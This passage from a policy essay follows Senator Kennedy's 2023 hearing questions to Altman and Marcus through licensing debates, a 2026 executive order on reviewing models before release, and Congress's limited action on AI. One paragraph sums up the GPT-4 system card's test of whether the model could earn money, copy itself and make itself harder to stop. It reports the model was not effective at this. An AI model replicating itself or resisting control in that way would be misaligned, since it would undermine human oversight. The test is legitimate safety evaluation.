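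Lawsuits would avoid the problem Kennedy had run into, since a court can hear a case without anyone appointing a regulator. But judges and juries would still have to get expertise from expert witnesses, and the companies could hire many of the best. Of the articles that mentioned Kennedy's question, The Verge's also quoted Hawley's warning but did not connect the two.

Kennedy has a reasonable defense against Gladstone's fox-and-henhouse charge. He had begun with the hypothesis that Congress lacked knowledge, and both of his questions about staffing were about who was "qualified". A senator who takes that hypothesis seriously has to look for experts somewhere. He also went on to ask Altman about money, an obvious question for a man who had just recommended rules for his own industry and offered to suggest who should enforce them. On the Media's clip stops just before that question, so its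 listeners heard Gladstone's charge without the part of the exchange that best answers it. Fox reported the money question, and HYGO emphasized it by advertising a "Salary Reveal" in its title.

The defense that Kennedy was checking for a conflict of interest is only partly convincing. He asked about money after he had accepted the offer of names, and he ended by advising Altman to get a lawyer or an agent, which is not how senators usually talk to a witness whose motives they doubt. If he was checking for a conflict, he checked only for the simplest kind, and Altman's answer covered only his personal stake in OpenAI. A chief executive with no equity can still want his company to win, and so can the people he recommends.

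Marcus gave a better reply to the critics, and to some extent to Kennedy, later that week. TechCrunch asked him where impartial authorities would come from, since everyone who knew anything about these systems seemed to work for a company already. "I'm not," he said, and added that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, wasn't either. He put the number of computer scientists with some relevant expertise at 100,000, and said that not all of them were working for Google or Microsoft on contract. The figure was loose, and testing the most powerful models takes much more than "some facet of expertise", as he put it. He admitted that finding enough auditors, and giving them a reason to do the work, was "a real worry". He also said he was interested in a role himself, so he was not wholly disinterested. Still, Congress could have approached the people he described without going through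 OpenAI. Kennedy had asked only Altman about qualified people, while Marcus was sitting next to him.

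## What came of the questions, June 2023 to December 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record lists written follow-up questions from Kennedy to two of the three witnesses, Altman and Marcus. It lists none from him to Montgomery, so her June 5 reply answered only Durbin and Blumenthal (Montgomery, 2023).

### The written answers

Kennedy asked Altman what Congress should consider most when writing AI laws and which dangerous capability evaluations OpenAI used. He also asked for "a specific list of tests" that a model has to pass before release. The last two requests followed up on Altman's statement to Kennedy in May that there should be specific tests, and on his offer to send a long list.

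On the first question, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He compared this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models that would need a licence and how to spare small firms. He gave the same five paragraphs, word for word, in answer to a similar question from Durbin about guardrails.

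For the list of evaluations, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI reported the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This was a real answer to Kennedy, though not in plain English, and it takes up about 60 pages of the official record. The safety challenges it lists include made-up facts, privacy, weapons and cyberattacks. The card also covers the self-replication test Altman had mentioned to Kennedy. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set GPT-4 up to run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, then tested whether it could make money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. GPT-4 was not effective at this in preliminary experiments, though the center did not have the final version that OpenAI released.

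Altman did not give him a list of tests a model must pass, because OpenAI did not use one. Altman wrote that a safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or newer capabilities, while models similar to existing ones skipped the board and might get fewer checks. OpenAI "will sometimes set specific targets", such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had stabilized, or "converged". Five weeks earlier Altman had told Kennedy that outside experts should check models against "percentages of performance". The two statements do not conflict, because in the earlier one he was proposing a future government standard. But OpenAI had few pass marks that legislators could have copied into a bill.

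Altman also did not name anyone who might run an agency in his answers to Kennedy, who had not asked for names in his written questions. If OpenAI sent the recommendations Altman had offered, it sent them separately.

Marcus had replied on June 13. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) does not reprint the senators' questions, but the last three answers appear to be those to Kennedy, because they fit his questions and the official record places Marcus's answers to him last. In the first of the three, Marcus wrote that AI moves fast, government moves slowly and nobody fully understands how current systems work. Kennedy had asked in May for two or three measures, and Marcus listed eight, including national and global AI agencies, audits after release, and licensing and watermarking so that victims can trace liability.

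Marcus's second answer is more useful. He proposed something like clinical trials for large-scale releases, with outside experts who could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. Registration would at least let the government know about small projects, which his 100-million-user threshold in May would not have done, though Kennedy's "berserk wing" would be unlikely to register. Marcus suggested starting from the FDA's organization chart when designing the agency, with different directors for different kinds of AI or risks.

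### Licensing after the hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley took up the licensing idea that summer. Their framework called for licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, and liability when AI products cause harm. Hawley had warned in May that industries capture their regulators, but he was now proposing a new regulator. At the subcommittee's hearing on September 12, 2023, Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

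Ossoff asked there whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said it would mostly cover deployment, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, thought regulators could control the use of models but would struggle to control their creation, because people could train them in any country and carry even very large ones on a USB drive. If Dally was right, a licence would restrict companies with products to sell but would not apply in practice to many of the people Kennedy was worried about.

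Congress passed no licensing law, and by May 2025 Altman no longer seemed to want one. He testified that month before the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz, by then its chairman, asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, contrasted this with his 2023 call for a licensing agency and noted that senators hardly challenged him about the change.

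Cruz's wording invited that answer, since few witnesses would defend anything "heavy-handed". Altman also told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and told Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. Tech Policy Press overstated his position in its introduction to the transcript, writing that he had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval. Still, the plan Altman gave Kennedy was a form of prior approval, and in 2025 he made no exception for the most powerful models.

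Altman explained that he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far". Senators' questions to him had also shifted, from mostly safety in 2023 to mostly how to beat China in 2025. A critic could add that a company building enormous data centers had more to lose from delay, but the testimony does not show which reason mattered most.

### The 2026 order

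The federal government did begin reviewing models before release, but by executive order. President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under its voluntary framework, developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

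The clause addressed a fear that had nearly stopped the order. The White House called off an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reported worries that voluntary review would slow American companies or turn into licensing. Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, with the access period cut from 90 days to 30. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Marcus had made the same comparison when speaking to Kennedy three years before, but the signed text rules out that approach.

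Within weeks the government had shown that it could pressure AI companies without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for a time. The department relented after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released it publicly on July 9 after getting what it called a green light. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Smillie (2026) quoted Altman calling government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

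Critics from different political camps said this was in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that its writer had been right to predict an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion.

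In practice, the arrangement worked much like licensing for the largest developers that summer, though the order's defenders are right that its text requires no permit. A company that has watched the government force a rival's models off the market will not feel free to refuse a review. Altman conceded this in September, when he told Axios that the review of OpenAI's Astra model was voluntary, "But we of course did it."

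Altman had told Kennedy he wanted a different system, with a new agency, known standards and independent auditors. The White House did not plan to publish its framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes one element of the order as promising, a government benchmark for when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Kennedy had asked Altman for something close to that in writing, but OpenAI did not have one to send.

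In June 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI wanted key states to pass matching laws, which would together serve as a national framework in the absence of a federal one.

### Altman's equity

Altman's statement to Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI was accurate about shares he held directly, but it omitted an indirect interest. OpenAI said on a 2023 web page about its structure that he had this interest through a small investment made by a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, before he worked at OpenAI full-time. Marcus criticized the omission in The Guardian in August 2024. That December, Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss that he still had a sliver of equity through the Y Combinator fund. He said he had also had some through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, but had since sold it.

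These stakes were small, and Altman's wish for OpenAI to succeed can be explained without them, but he had left them out of his sworn testimony. His other investments, which The Wall Street Journal estimated in June 2024 to be worth at least $2.8 billion, are more relevant to Kennedy's question about whether he made a lot of money. Some of the companies he had invested in did business with OpenAI, so he could gain from its growth without owning any of it. He received no stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

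### Kennedy's later record

At the September 2023 hearing, Kennedy said most senators knew little more about AI than that it could greatly improve people's lives, "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He exempted Blumenthal and Hawley, who he said knew a lot about the subject. In May he had only asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI.

His view of what Congress would do had also changed, at least in emphasis. In May he had warned of lawmakers "plunging in with enthusiasm". Now he thought they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected "baby steps".

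Kennedy's own small step was the AI Labeling Act, a bill with Schatz. Kennedy said it would require anyone who owned a "robot" that produced content for consumers to tell them that a robot had made it and who owned the robot. When he tried the idea on the three witnesses, all of them broadly accepted disclosing that a robot had made the content, but they had more trouble with identifying the owner. Smith and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, both wanted room for anonymous political speech, and Smith pointed out that the Federalist Papers appeared under a pseudonym.

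The bill suits a Congress that does not understand AI, because a member can understand it without knowing how a model works, and a badly drafted label would do limited damage. It would not protect against anyone trying to kill people. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and four months later Schatz was still asking witnesses whether labels would help.

Kennedy also worked with Klobuchar on the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let local news organizations bargain with online platforms. Klobuchar said the bill covered generative AI platforms that use news without paying. Kennedy's clearest recorded vote on AI came on July 1, 2025, when he and 98 other senators voted to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Only Tillis voted to keep it. It is hard to infer any one senator's reasons from such a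 lopsided vote, but Kennedy did side with letting states regulate AI while Congress had not.

### Did Congress come to understand AI?

Members made a visible effort to learn about AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums the day after the September 2023 hearing, as Tech Policy Press noted. By that December, senators had heard from company heads, researchers and other outsiders at nine forums, mostly behind closed doors. Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap in May 2024. In the House, Obernolte chaired a bipartisan task force of 24 members, which reported in December 2024.

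The questions senators asked in public are better evidence of their understanding than their attendance at a forum, though staff write many of the questions. Ossoff asked good ones in September 2023. Smith, who had been thinking about AI rules for years, called one of them critical and admitted that people in the industry were still working on it. Hirono was candid about learning as she went. She had concluded that AI was "ubiquitous" and could be used in any endeavor, and she asked how the government could avoid unintended consequences when other rules already covered so many of those uses. Her concern was sensible, but it didn't require much technical knowledge.

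The May 2025 hearing was less encouraging. Two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Klobuchar, who had co-written an AI bill, described hallucinations (false statements that chatbots present as fact) as "newer to me", according to the transcript. Cruz said that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, had been "overwhelmingly defeated". California's legislature had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Cruz's mistake was about lawmaking rather than technology, but his committee was the one most likely to write a federal alternative.

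These senators sat on committees that dealt with AI, so they probably knew more than most of their colleagues. The evidence, together with Kennedy's own assessment, makes his first hypothesis very likely true for 2023. The evidence is weaker for 2026, after three years of near-constant news coverage of AI.

### Did Congress plunge in?

Congress did little to regulate AI in this period. Its main AI-related law was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It does not regulate the development of AI. Congress also added AI provisions to its annual defense bills, but larger proposals were less successful.

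| Proposal | Main idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | licences and an oversight body for high-risk AI | no licensing law followed |
| AI Labeling Act (2023) | labels on AI-generated content | expired in January 2025 |
| Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (2023) | collective bargaining for news publishers | expired in January 2025 |
| Seven Senate Commerce Committee bills (2024) | technical standards, scholarships, help for small businesses | stalled at the end of 2024 |
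| Limit on state AI laws (2025) | stop states from enforcing their own rules | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |

The failure of the seven Commerce Committee bills is the most telling, because several were modest. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said they got stuck after the 2024 election because Cruz was not ready to negotiate. Cruz objected on principle, saying that "standards" is often a code word for regulation and that regulation had killed technology in Europe. So at least some of the restraint came from a senator's opposition to such rules on their merits and had little to do with how well anyone understood AI.

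In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, published in September 2026, Altman said of his 2023 testimony, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He attributed Congress's inaction to the pace of the technology and to how hard people find it to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation". Kennedy had feared that lawmakers who did not understand AI would regulate it anyway, but by Altman's account, not knowing what to regulate had held them back.
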